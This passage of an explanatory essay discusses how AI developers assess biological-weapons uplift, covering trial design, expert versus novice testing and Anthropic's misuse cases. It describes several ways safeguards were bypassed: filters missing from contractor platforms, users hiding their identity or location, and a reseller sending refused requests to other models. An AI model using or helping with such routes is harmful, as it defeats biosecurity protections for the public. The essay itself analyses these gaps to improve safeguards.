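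A company that builds a safeguard still has to apply it everywhere. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons requests in May 2025. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. An assessment that assumed the filters covered all users would have been wrong for eleven months, though the gap doesn't show that anyone misused a model.

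Companies should also decide in advance which results would make them act. This is hard because the same result can lead to different decisions under different rules. The Active Site trial found no statistically significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a doubling. A company that acted only on a significant effect would have done nothing, while one that acted unless it could rule out a doubling would have strengthened its safeguards. If the aim is to show that a model is safe, the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than statistical significance, and a small trial can never be very reassuring because its interval is wide.

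Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives nearly the opposite advice about government regulation. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that new rules often reflect fears instead of data, and that governments should first study what a technology can do in practice. Both positions can be reasonable, because a company can loosen a filter in a day, while a law may last for decades. But filters also hinder researchers working on vaccines and treatments. Whether someone accepts this before the evidence is in depends on whether they think a catastrophe is plausible within a few years or that tacit knowledge makes it very unlikely.

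### Whether to test novices or experts

Some critics argue that the Active Site trial tested the wrong people, because skilled users will benefit from a new model first. Skilled users know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time novices succeed, people with partial expertise may have been getting dangerous help for years. A safety threshold based on novices would then be crossed too late to serve as a warning.

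The usual reply is that there are far more novices. The number of extra successes depends on how many people try and how much AI raises their success rate:

extra successes = number who try × increase in success rate

If 1,000 novices tried to make a weapon for every skilled person who did, a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the novices' success rate would produce as many extra successes as a rise of 10 points in the skilled group's. An effect on novices far too small for any trial to detect could therefore matter more than a large effect on skilled people. But nobody knows how many people in either group would try, and we can't work that out by counting biology graduates.

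The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main danger as a lower barrier for less-skilled people and states. These concerns are useful for choosing what to test, but they may overstate the risk, since Parry and colleagues' forecasters also expected AI to help novices more than it did.

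The critics can point out that skilled people sometimes carry out attacks. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States probably came from a government biodefence researcher. That case is evidence about intent rather than uplift, because someone who can already do the work has little to gain from a chatbot.

That suggests the largest gains may be among people who can do most of a project but lack one or two kinds of expertise. Unlike most novices, they can turn good advice into a finished result, but they could not finish without it, as the best experts could. The bird flu dispute was also about this group. Yet as of mid-2026, no published bench trial had compared people with laboratory experience who used AI with similar people who did not. The evidence on them comes from planning exercises and is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts appeared to gain more than students, while in Anthropic's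 crop exercise, general microbiologists nearly matched the specialists.

Testing trained people is harder because their experience varies widely. A biologist three years out of a doctorate and one with twenty years in virology are both experts. A small trial could easily end up with more of the veterans in one group by chance.

One solution is a crossover trial, in which everyone does one task with AI and a different task of similar difficulty without it. Half use AI first and half use it second, so that practice does not favour either condition. Comparing each person with themselves removes most of the effect of differences in experience and reduces the number of people needed.

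In a crossover trial, what people learn from AI in the first task may help them in the second, which would understate the uplift. The two tasks must also be equally hard, and the results of earlier trials suggest that researchers predict difficulty poorly. Since most experts would complete a routine task with or without AI, the trial would have to measure time, errors or attempts as well as completion. More difficult research would be a better test, but Righetti notes that success is harder to define there.

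### What Anthropic saw scientists do

Companies can also learn from how people use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of Claude use that Anthropic thought could support biological weapons development. All five involved working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

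The help Anthropic describes was with writing, study planning, data analysis and computing, not bench technique. In one case the scientist had access only to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In another, a more capable model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Across all the cases it had seen, Anthropic thought the assistance ranged from "document curation to true research assistance and acceleration".

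These users already had training, colleagues and, in at least some cases, laboratories. They were supplementing their tacit knowledge with a system that handles codified knowledge quickly, which is the case the critics of novice trials have in mind. A trial with undergraduates would provide little evidence of how much such people gain.

However, the cases don't show how much the scientists gained. Anthropic could see what people asked and what Claude answered, but not what happened later in the laboratory, and it had no similar scientists without Claude for comparison. Drafting an application in an hour might save weeks of writing without speeding up any experiments. The cases are also only the most notable ones. In 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

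Gregory Koblentz, who wrote *Living Weapons*, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that it is impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. In his view, scientists have peaceful reasons to study all the diseases and toxins involved, and military institutes also do defensive work. Some of the scientists had hidden their identity or location to get access to Claude. Koblentz said this could point to a secret programme, but could equally mean that researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable wanted the best tools for their careers. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat resulting from Claude's help.

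The cases are more informative about safeguards. Anthropic had designed its biology filter mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. In two of the five cases, scientists were working on new compounds that could have medical or harmful uses, and the filter let most of the work through, as intended. A company that assesses uplift only for novices may therefore build safeguards that stop only novices. In another case, a platform that resold access to Claude sent the requests Claude refused to other companies' models, so an assessment of one model may not reflect the help its users can get.

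Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot judge a skilled user's intentions from the text of a technical question, and that developers need to check who the user is. It already sells its newest model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

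Most uplift assessments are voluntary. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Gounder that no US government policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks that could threaten national security. A company can therefore choose its own thresholds and test subjects, and decide how much of the evidence to publish.

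### Assessing the whole programme

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks assessments are too narrow in another way, because they isolate one technology or one stage of the work. She wants analysts to ask which stage a new tool speeds up, whether the benefit extends to later stages, what complications the tool introduces, and whether using it requires new expertise that is hard to acquire. For example, a tool might save months of design work but produce designs that the production staff don't know how to handle.

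The step arithmetic supports her, because a later step that almost everyone fails can cancel most of the gains on earlier ones. But the untested stages are not always the hard ones. If AI helps with several stages at once, including coordination between specialists, a study of one stage could underestimate AI's overall effect.

No one can safely run an experiment on a whole weapons programme, so an assessment of one has to combine trials of harmless tasks, historical cases and expert judgement. Analysts can then explain away any unwelcome result by pointing to a stage that nobody tested. They could guard against this by writing down beforehand which stages they consider decisive and what evidence would change their minds, as Hong and colleagues did for a single trial.

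Her other proposal is easier to carry out. She suggests that a body such as the US National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health work with scientists who use AI in their experiments, and record what they accomplish, where they get stuck and how they solve the problem. Such a study could follow people from their conversations with AI to their work in the laboratory, which Anthropic could not do, and include the failures that companies and laboratories rarely publish.

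The participants would mostly be trained scientists with legitimate aims and good equipment, so the results would apply better to skilled users than to novices. An observational study couldn't measure uplift without a comparison group, but it could show whether experienced people catch the errors that misled the Active Site participants, and whether they still turn to colleagues for what AI explains badly. Researchers could use those observations to choose tasks for the first bench trials with experts.
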